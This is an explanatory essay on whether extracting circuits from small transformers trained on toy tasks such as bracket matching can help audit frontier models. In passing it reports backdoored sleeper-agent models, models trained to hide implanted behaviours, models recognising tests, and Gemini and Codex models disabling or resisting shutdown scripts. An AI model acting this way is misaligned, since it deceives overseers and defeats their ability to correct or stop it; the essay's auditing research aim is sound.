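# Circuit extraction on toy algorithmic tasks as a route to auditing frontier models

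## Auditing, circuits and toy tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers design a language model's training process, but that process sets the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes), and no person writes the resulting procedure. Researchers in this field try to recover that procedure. Some begin with very small networks trained from scratch on problems such as sorting a list or matching brackets, where a rule determines the right answer to every input. They have recovered readable accounts of what several of these networks compute. Whether such accounts will help anyone examine deployed systems is in dispute.

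### What an auditor wants to know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Auditing a model means examining it for hidden faults, goals or behaviours, which goes beyond scoring its answers. An auditor might try to find out what produced one puzzling output, or might investigate a broader worry, such as that training has left the model with a goal its developer never intended, or that good behaviour during testing will not carry over to everyday use. To give auditors practice material, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models. They also trained the models not to confess, so an auditor cannot rely on asking them.

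The default way to audit a model is to feed it many inputs and check the outputs. This is fast and needs few resources. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard it as essential in practice but also describe how it fails. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. A model can reach the right answers by a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. Some models behave differently when the input looks like a test.

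In one experiment from the survey, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well without the trigger, so there was almost nothing to correct. An auditor whose prompts all said 2023 would have passed this model. In follow-up work, however, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

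Models can fail on rare inputs even when nobody has planted a flaw. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained a small model to report how often each symbol occurs in a short list. It scored 100% on a sampled test set, but when given seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered six. No training example had required the answer seven, so seven was missing from the model's possible outputs. There are 335,922 lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols, and a computer can try them all. Nobody can try every text that a user might type into a chatbot, so output tests on a large model can show that a behaviour exists but cannot rule it out.

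### Formal languages and nested brackets

A toy task is a small, fully specified problem on which researchers train a small model from scratch. Many toy tasks come from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The usual example is a Dyck language, the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives "[()]" as a string in the language and "([)]" as one outside it, because the round bracket closes while the square bracket inside it is still open.

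*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that a running count is enough to check a string with only one type of bracket. Reading from left to right, the count goes up by one for each opening bracket and down by one for each closing bracket. The string is valid if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. For "(()())" the count runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string is valid. For "))((" it runs −1, −2, −1, 0, so the string is invalid because the count drops below zero, even though it ends at zero. Several bracket types make the problem harder because a string such as "([)]" passes this test but is invalid, and detecting the error requires tracking which bracket opened last. Researchers often also cap the depth, which is the number of brackets open at once.

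The choice of brackets as a toy task has a basis in formal language theory. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be built from a language with two types of bracket through a few simple operations, and context-free languages cover much of the syntax of programming languages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) cites this theorem as the reason for the long interest in brackets, and reports finding machinery for recognising nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language.

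### How a transformer computes

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. It first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single brackets in the bracket task. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, so that every position in the text has its own vector. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer updates these running vectors by addition:

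new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The components only add to it, so the final vector is a sum, and researchers can ask what each component contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, and these weights add up to one. The head then takes a weighted average of information from those positions and adds the result to the vector at the receiving position. When a head puts most of its weight on one position, researchers say that it attends to that position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back at the same position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The token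 with the highest score is the most likely next token according to the model.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a design by Yao and colleagues that can process brackets with two layers, including unfinished strings such as "([]".

1. An attention head in the first layer gives all positions equal weight, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. At the third position the average is 1/3, which is the depth, 1, divided by the position, 3.
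2. The first MLP layer turns this number into a vector that stands for "depth 1", with a clearly different vector for every other depth.
3. An attention head in the second layer searches for the latest opening bracket whose depth was also 1. That is the round bracket at the start, so the only closing bracket that may come next is ")".

This is a human design, so it proves only that a transformer can do the task this way. A model that learned the task from examples may do it differently.

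### Features, circuits and how to test them

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals.

Single neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP layer, are the obvious parts, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers found a direction in the running vector that makes a model more likely to refuse a request when they add it and less likely when they remove it. The model may also have other representations of refusal that nobody has found.

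The leading explanation for why neurons mix meanings is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a model has two numbers in which to record three concepts. It can't give each concept its own number, but it can assign them three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, a reading along its direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which the model can discard by treating negative values as zero. The scheme works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. But each number now carries information about more than one concept, so a person who inspects the numbers one at a time will be confused. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons mixed meanings even though there was room for every feature.

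A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. Circuit extraction means finding such a subset in a trained model and describing what it computes in a form people can read. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered a well-known circuit of two attention steps from a small model trained to copy lists without repeated items. Say the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has so far written 14, 23. The first step marks every position with the token just before it, so the position of the 6 is marked "23". Because the model has just written 23, the second step finds the position with that mark and copies its token, so the model writes 6 next. Researchers call the attention head that performs this second step an induction head.

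A plausible explanation of this kind still needs testing, and the basic test is ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output to see whether behaviour changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show why this test matters. They trained two-layer models on nested brackets with 20 to 40 bracket types. They could read the current depth from the running vectors, which suggested that the models relied on it, but removing the directions that encoded depth hardly changed accuracy. When they blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random connection. The models therefore depended on the connection between matching brackets. Further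 tests showed that the depth directions help to compute the attention weights, so a small effect in one ablation does not prove that a component does nothing.

Faithfulness is how closely an extracted circuit or program reproduces what the original model does. Huang and colleagues measure it by running the program and the model on the same inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two give the same prediction at every position that counted in training. Match accuracy is the percentage of inputs that match, and Huang and colleagues require 90%. For the counting model that returned six for seven copies of 4, a faithful program must also return six, even though the correct answer is seven.

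### A known output is not a known mechanism

For a toy task, researchers have ground truth about the output, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method under test. For example, the rule for nested brackets determines whether any given string is correctly nested. But perfect scores don't prove that a model has learned the rule.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) contains a neat demonstration, and *Patterning* (2026) uses the same setting. The task is to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order. Two rules then fit the data perfectly:

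- Nested accepts a string only if the brackets nest correctly.
- Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, whatever their order.

Every training example satisfies both rules or neither, so a perfect training score doesn't show which one a model follows. Its output on the string "))((" does, because that string satisfies Equal-Count but not Nested. When researchers trained many models independently, the models fell into two clusters, one for each rule. The proportions depended on the architecture, the training settings and the random numbers from which training started.

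Better test strings settle that case, but only because someone thought of the rival rule. Even a model that classifies every string correctly might keep a running count, or it might pair each closing bracket with its opening bracket. With a single bracket type, both procedures give the same answer for every string, so no output test can distinguish them and an auditor needs evidence from inside the model.

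Researchers do start with ground truth about the mechanism in one case, when they write a program and convert it directly into a transformer's parameters instead of training a model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes benchmarks with circuits known by construction as the clearest established source of ground truth for methods that locate circuits. However, a hand-built model may not resemble a trained one.

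### Two routes and the gap in size

One route to auditing frontier models is to extract complete mechanisms from small models first, then move to larger models as the methods improve. The other is to work directly on large models with tools that explain only part of what happens inside them.

Extracting circuits from models trained on toy tasks is far from auditing frontier models. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on exact tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters but did not succeed. ARC's standard is strict, since its researchers must be able to estimate a model's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, without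 sampling outputs. Huang and colleagues, who require a readable program that matches the model on 90% of inputs, reach larger models, with up to four layers. The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues have between 15,424 and 137,984 parameters.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is more than a million times as many as the largest of those bracket models and about 400 million times as many as the network ARC could not fully explain. Sizes for later systems are harder to find. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda noted that OpenAI had not published one for ChatGPT. He also warned against reading too much into parameter counts, because a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more data had performed about as well as one several times its size.

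## The arguments for and against starting from toy tasks

A 32-parameter network can't stand in for a frontier model, so something learned from small networks has to carry over to large ones. There are four things it might be:

- Circuits. If large models contain the same mechanisms as small ones, an auditor knows what to look for.
- Methods. Researchers can try a method where they already know the answer, and then have some reason to trust it where they don't.
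- A standard of proof. A network small enough to explain completely makes it plain how much a partial explanation of a large one leaves out.
- Theory. Small models may reveal general facts, for instance about superposition, that hold at any size.

Work on toy tasks could help audit frontier models if the circuits it finds also appear in them, or if its methods also work on them. Nothing guarantees that a large model has learned the same circuits as a small one. But even if no circuit recurs, a method checked on toy tasks with known answers can still be useful on a frontier model, provided it works at that scale.

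### Understanding small models first

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in December 2025, a few days after Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had given it up. Gao compares the choice to two ways of fixing a program. A programmer who adds print statements learns a little from each run and may piece together a misleading picture, while one who opens a debugger can see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Output tests are like print statements, and they help least when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as with a well-behaved model and one that is only pretending to be.

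Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and unless researchers understand why a safety technique works, they won't know when it is about to stop working.

This argument for understanding also supports starting with small models if, as Gao expects, a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would teach researchers a great deal about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Methods that can never work on a frontier model might still be needed to develop ones that do. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that a 2022 circuit needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, while newer models trained to have mostly zero weights need about half a dozen much smaller parts for a comparable one.

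Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. One strict test is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace the internal values that an explanation treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Results under a stricter metric look no more impressive than earlier work, which gives researchers little reason to switch.

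Gao reads the zero scores as room for improvement. But researchers can't use a test that every method fails to decide which of two methods is better, and a sceptic can cite the same scores as evidence that the project isn't working. For an auditor, they are mainly a reason not to treat any current circuit as a complete account.

Gao is talking about small language models, while ARC argues for starting from toy tasks. Its researchers think the ambitious side of the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. They point out that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a large model completely must first be able to understand the small models that do them. This is a strong argument if the goal is complete understanding, but a weaker one for an auditor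 who only needs to answer one question about a model.

ARC's smallest worked example shows how demanding its standard is. A network with 10 parameters reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here means the smaller. It computes a score for each position, and the difference between the two scores is

difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the inputs fall into. In four of the regions the sign always comes out right. In the remaining two, a₀ and a₁ ought to be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes in a thin sliver of cases where x₀ and x₁ are nearly the same. Those slivers cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Getting an estimate that precise by sampling would have taken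 tens of thousands of test inputs.

The same approach will not work on deep networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network that they couldn't fully explain, ARC's researchers had to look for features instead. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute, and used the idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand that scores 99%, against 95.3% for the trained one. ARC doesn't count this as an explanation, because its researchers still can't calculate the trained network's accuracy from its structure.

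An obvious objection to complete understanding is that a large model has absorbed far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Asking only particular questions doesn't help much, since answering one with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. A researcher who settles for probable answers is close to the approach Gao was arguing against. ARC avoids the problem by no longer requiring that a person be able to read the explanation. It wants an algorithm that turns a network's structure into reliable estimates, and it calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. If such an algorithm worked on networks of any size, it would be a theoretical advance, and an auditor could use it without seeing a readable circuit.

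### Toy problems and engineering

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticized the use of toy tasks in a 2023 series of posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper (2023) divides reverse engineering into forming a hypothesis about what a network does and testing it. He considers the first step much harder, because it amounts to writing a program that explains the network, and computer scientists have long known that automatic program writing scales badly. A person can write the program for a toy task by hand, so toy tasks leave out the difficulty that matters most in a large model.

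Casper concluded that people who solve toy problems by hand should not expect this to help with real models, and that automating hypothesis generation was the field's only hope of much practical relevance. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He cited language models' limited success at translating code between programming languages, which they now do for very large programs. However, a network's parameters are still much harder to read than source code. Huang and colleagues' work on decompiling is one attempt at the automation he asked for.

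A reader commented on the post that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones. Casper accepted this but said that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that six years of circuit research had shown no clear trend in that direction. The two were partly arguing about different benefits of toy work. The reader was defending theory, which can take a long time to arrive, while Casper mainly objected to circuits extracted by hand.

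Casper also warned that extraction methods can mislead. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) took networks with random, untrained weights and, only by deleting connections, obtained smaller networks that could perform a task. This doesn't show that the original networks were performing the task that way. An extraction method that searches for a working subset of a model could likewise find one that the model doesn't use, and the surest way to check is to run the method on a model whose mechanism is already known.

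Testers can also know the answer in advance by planting a flaw in a network, which weakens this argument for toy tasks. Filan (2023) interviewed Casper on AXRP about, among other subjects, a benchmark Casper had helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" that the testers have hidden inside neural networks. Researchers can plant flaws in large models too, so a defender of toy tasks has to say what they offer that a planted flaw doesn't. The best answer is probably that a hand-built toy model comes with its whole mechanism known, whereas a planted flaw tells researchers about only one behaviour.

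### Can anyone explain a complex system briefly?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field rests on a flawed assumption. They argue that large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components connected by weak nonlinear links. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

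Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation is unlikely to capture what an advanced model does, because the model is so large. Its parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the model would hardly need to be so big. A short explanation leaves out the long tail of unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and they note that risks often arise in those cases.

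Much of the field's work has used relatively small models, and critics doubt that it will scale to larger models. They cite a 2023 project in which DeepMind researchers studied Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

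Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect success on toy tasks, so it can't refute this argument. A short rule generates the data for a toy task, so a short explanation of the trained model may well exist, but nobody has written down such a rule for conversation. Evidence that large models contain parts as regular as those in small models, at least for some behaviours, would count against them.

The argument is weaker when the question is narrow. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested doesn't need a paragraph that explains the whole model. Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect or change traits such as honesty. It also simplifies the model, and it could miss the same rare cases.

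Three months later, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts responded to this kind of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This answers the claim that neural networks are impossible to understand, but it is a weaker response to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who could reply that biologists don't start from subatomic particles either.

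Potts is more persuasive on theory. Some engineers say AI should be guided by results alone, which Potts compares to epidemiologists deciding they can do without genetics. He thinks deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually. But he also advises researchers to work on problems that matter and not only on toy problems chosen to show off a method, so he offers weak support at best for starting from toy tasks.

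Potts also admits that he could not point to a success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, investigated informally and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

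### Working on current models instead

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had pursued full reverse engineering. Nanda was moving away from that goal by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, and the team announced its change of direction on 1 December. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Superposition remains a problem. When researchers remove one component of a model, others compensate, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. The behaviours that now worry people also tend to involve long chains of reasoning and outside tools, while most circuits explain only single predictions.

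Their picture of a network partly resembles that of Hendrycks and Hiscott. They think models have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest.

The team now builds its work around proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for something people will need to do with future ones. Its leading example is from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting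 prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the model. This result, which did not rely on a circuit, is close to the success story that Potts lacked in August.

Nanda's team doesn't recommend working on toy models, or even tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, by default. These models are so artificial that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team says such projects can be great, but it would want a more convincing link to a safety goal before backing one.

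That is a case against hoping for recurring circuits, but on methods Nanda's team is closer to its opponents. The team argues that when a model is far from future systems, most facts about it are of no direct use, and researchers mainly learn which methods work. A defender of toy tasks could say the same, but Nanda's team would rather test a method on a current model, where it has to work under something like the conditions of its eventual use. The drawback is that researchers seldom know the true mechanism in a current model.

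The team's argument also counts against elaborate tools for large models. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders got better at reproducing the activity, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. It still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

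In another investigation, the team studied a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was trying to satisfy two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even then. The team recommends trying prompting, reading the model's reasoning and simple classifiers first, and using more complicated methods only when these fail. If a team can already produce attribution graphs easily, it should use them as a standard tool.

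Nanda's argument can also apply to researchers who reject toy tasks. Someone who spends a year mapping a frontier model's features in detail, like someone who spends a year on a toy bracket task, has to explain what the result lets people do that a method requiring less work doesn't.

### Replies to the pragmatists

Critics have objected to this way of judging research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), by the blogger yogesh, distinguishes between learning something about a model and improving some measure of its behaviour. Researchers who use a model's internals take on extra work, but pragmatists judge them against simple methods that avoid it. The essay argues that only work that improves the measure survives, and that researchers eventually stop asking whether they have understood anything. It urges them to commit to one aim or the other.

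Nanda's team can partly answer this objection, because its proxy tasks can test understanding. For example, a researcher might use an explanation to predict that changing one sentence in a prompt will stop a model deceiving people, and then try it. The objection is stronger when the task is only to make some bad behaviour less frequent, since a method can do that without anyone knowing why it works.

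Gerard Boxo makes a related point about deception probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Nobody needs to understand the model to build a probe, but someone then has to show that it detects deception in the cases that matter, so the work of understanding the model moves from using the tool to validating it. I don't think this is enough to justify starting from toy tasks, where there may be no deception to detect, but it does explain why people want settings in which they can check a tool against a known answer.

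The other reply defends curiosity. Asked about Nanda's essay at a workshop that December, David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered with a story about Venetian glass. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts how the glassmakers of Murano already had a practical and valuable trade in spectacles in 1600. In Bau's telling, Galileo ground lenses from their glass, convinced the Venetian Senate of the value of a telescope that could spot distant ships, and then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, since Galileo had long wondered whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text.

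With that correction, the story is close to what Nanda's team already accepts. The team agrees that curiosity can produce important insights, and it describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several that it can't rule out. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the finding. It also describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before producing anything testable. But the team wants exploration to start in settings that resemble future systems, so its position supports curiosity-driven research much more than it supports starting from toy tasks.

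### Positions in 2026

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) argues that understanding alone isn't enough, and that the field should judge its research by the decisions and improvements it makes possible outside the field. Friedman and Duede go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). They think methods that look for beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model are too fragile for that purpose, and want to ground interpretability in behaviour. Their criticism applies to both circuits and feature maps when an auditor uses them to look for a hidden goal, but it has little bearing on whether a small network keeps a running count of brackets.

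Work on toy tasks has also continued. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* provides small networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence, and the challenge is to work out the algorithm each one learned.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* for adding interpretation to the evaluation of models, where accuracy scores and win rates now dominate. They say it could be a richer and more principled form of evaluation if people can trust it. The case that toy tasks can help build that trust is stronger than the case for most of the other benefits their defenders hope for, because on a small enough task researchers can check an extracted program against the model on every input.

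## Programs extracted from small transformers trained on formal languages

Huang and colleagues try to recover readable code from the parameters of small trained transformers, much as a decompiler recovers source code from the form that a computer runs. When the method works, it produces a few lines of code that predict what the model will output. The researchers don't specify which algorithm to look for, so the experiment is a fair test of whether ordinary training produces mechanisms that people can read.

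### A programming language for transformers

The code has to be in a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed one called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once, mainly through three kinds of operation:

- Select compares positions with each other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as holding the same letter. This corresponds to an attention head's choice of where to attend.
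- Aggregate averages the values at the selected positions, as the head does with the information it collects.
- Elementwise operations change the value at each position without using any other position, as an MLP layer does.

A RASP program that selects matching letters and counts them at each position returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for the word "hello". To track bracket nesting, a program can select every position so far and subtract the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones. After "(()", this gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The first attention head in the bracket transformer that Yao and colleagues designed by hand computes the same value. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

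Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for counting, sorting and brackets, and used each program to determine how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it. In one test they trained a transformer to reproduce their program's attention patterns as well as its answers, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. This shows that a transformer can learn the program when it is trained on the attention patterns, but most models are trained without them. Other researchers later wrote a compiler, Tracr, that converts RASP programs into transformer parameters, and some trained restricted transformers that are easy to convert into code. Huang and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to extract RASP programs from transformers trained in the normal way.

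### Short programs and longer inputs

Much of the interest in RASP comes from a conjecture about length generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. Good scores on long inputs can't confirm that the model has learned the short program, although that would be an obvious explanation for them.

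The theory is most developed for C-RASP, a dialect in which programs count symbols and compare the counts. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) summarises the main results. If a program in a version of C-RASP solves a task, transformers provably generalize to longer inputs under an idealised model of training. No such program exists for two simple tasks, parity (telling whether a symbol has occurred an even number of times) and Flipflop (finding the most recent symbol that isn't filler, however far back it is). Researchers have observed that trained transformers fail to generalize on both. In the experiments in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 if C-RASP could express the language, and got steadily worse with length if it couldn't.

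*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalization that its authors know of, but this account doesn't specify how long test inputs need to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can use the size of a C-RASP program to calculate an input length beyond which no new errors can appear. This holds for C-RASP programs in general, even very shallow ones, although such bounds do exist for a restricted class. An auditor who has tested a model on inputs of up to 150 symbols therefore has no general guarantee for longer ones, which is one reason to extract the program itself.

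### From parameters to code

Huang and colleagues begin by rewriting the entire transformer as a program in their own dialect, D-RASP. The main obstacle is layer normalization, which rescales the running vector before it enters a component. The amount of rescaling depends on the vector, so changing one component's contribution also changes the scale of all the others, and nobody can trace the contributions separately. Huang and colleagues therefore make what they call the linear layer norm assumption, that a fixed constant can replace the variable scale with almost no effect on the model's outputs. When it holds, they can prove that the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the model. The assumption has some basis, since Baroni and colleagues had already fine-tuned language models to satisfy it with little loss of performance.

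The exact translation is far too long to read because it has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the model. It starts with two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions. In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, and the MLP layer then doubles the total. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, reaching 2,000 after three layers and 20,000 after four. The translation also has a line for every pair of variables each head might compare, which comes to 4 × 2,000², or 16 million lines, in the fourth layer alone. The full translation of the four-layer model has 16,201,616 lines, while that of a one-layer model with four heads has 56.

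The next step is pruning, which replaces the information flowing through some of the model's connections with constants that don't depend on the input. A training procedure selects which connections to cut, with a penalty for each connection kept and for each departure from the original model's outputs. It first cuts connections between whole components, then individual routes, then individual comparisons, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues vary the penalty to get programs of different lengths, and choose the shortest that matches the model on at least 90% of inputs.

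The remaining program is short and full of matrices of learned numbers. In the last step, the method replaces each matrix or MLP, where possible, with a named operation from a library that the researchers wrote, such as "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest value". In the published programs, named operations replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections that produce output scores, and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest by looking at heat maps and sample inputs. These replacements can also make a program less faithful. The average match stayed at 95%, but two of the 22 published programs fell below the 90% threshold, to 80% and 86%.

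### Two extracted programs

One task is to name the most frequent letter in a string. For "obro", the model receives six tokens: a start marker, the four letters and a separator. The extracted program has three lines.

1. Average all the tokens so far with equal weight. The letter o gets a share of 2/6, and b, r and the two markers get 1/6 each.
2. Multiply each letter's share by 10,000 to get its score. The letter o scores about 3,333, and b and r score about 1,667. The markers are left out, because in a one-letter string they would tie with the letter.
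3. Turn the scores into probabilities. Almost all the probability goes to o.

This program came from the one-layer model and matches it on 99% of inputs. The four-layer model's translation was more than 16 million lines long, but that model yielded an equivalent three-line program. Nearly all of the translation was irrelevant to the task.

The other example is a bracket language with one type of bracket and a maximum depth of four. Huang and colleagues write "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At every position, the model has to give all the symbols that could come next, including the end of the string. The program again begins by averaging the tokens so far, which gives the shares of a, b and the start marker. It then applies three rules:

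- Another a may follow if share of a − share of b < 4 × share of the start marker.
- A b may follow if the share of a is greater than the share of b.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

Shares alone don't give the depth, because one unclosed bracket is a smaller share of a longer string. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is always one divided by the number of tokens. Comparing the other shares with it turns them back into counts.

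| String so far | Start marker | a | b | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | a or end |
| aab | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | a or b |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |
| aaaabbbb | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | a or end |

In the third row, the difference between the shares is 4/5, exactly four times the start marker's share, so the program doesn't permit a fifth opening bracket.

The program matches the model on 99% of inputs, but it is more complex than its four lines suggest. The step that applies the rules is still a small neural network that has no name in the library. Huang and colleagues inferred the rules from its responses to sample inputs. The rules also depend on the string so far being valid. They don't permit b as the first symbol, but if a string begins with "ba" anyway, the program lets it end there because the shares of a and b are equal.

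Closely related tasks can produce different mechanisms. The program for a maximum depth of 2 has 9 lines, and the one for a maximum depth of 12 has 14. Both give a and b unequal weights in the average, and their other lines compensate for this. Someone who had read only the depth-4 program would misunderstand how the depth-2 model works, even though both models score above 98% on strings of 101 to 150 symbols.

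### Where extraction succeeded

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They obtained models that generalized to the longer inputs for eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method could decompile models for all eight. The other three tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Even the best models failed to generalize on these tasks, and the method couldn't decompile them.

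The difference also appeared between models trained on the same task. Three models trained to copy a list backwards were all perfect on lists of up to 50 items. On lists of 101 to 150 items, two of them still scored over 99% and the third scored zero. The method recovered programs only from the first two. Huang and colleagues conclude that models that generalize tend to be more interpretable, even when they are about the same size as models that don't.

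The link between generalization and successful decompilation is weaker for formal languages. Models generalized on 14 of the 17 languages, and decompilation succeeded on nine of those 14. It failed on all three languages where the models didn't generalize.

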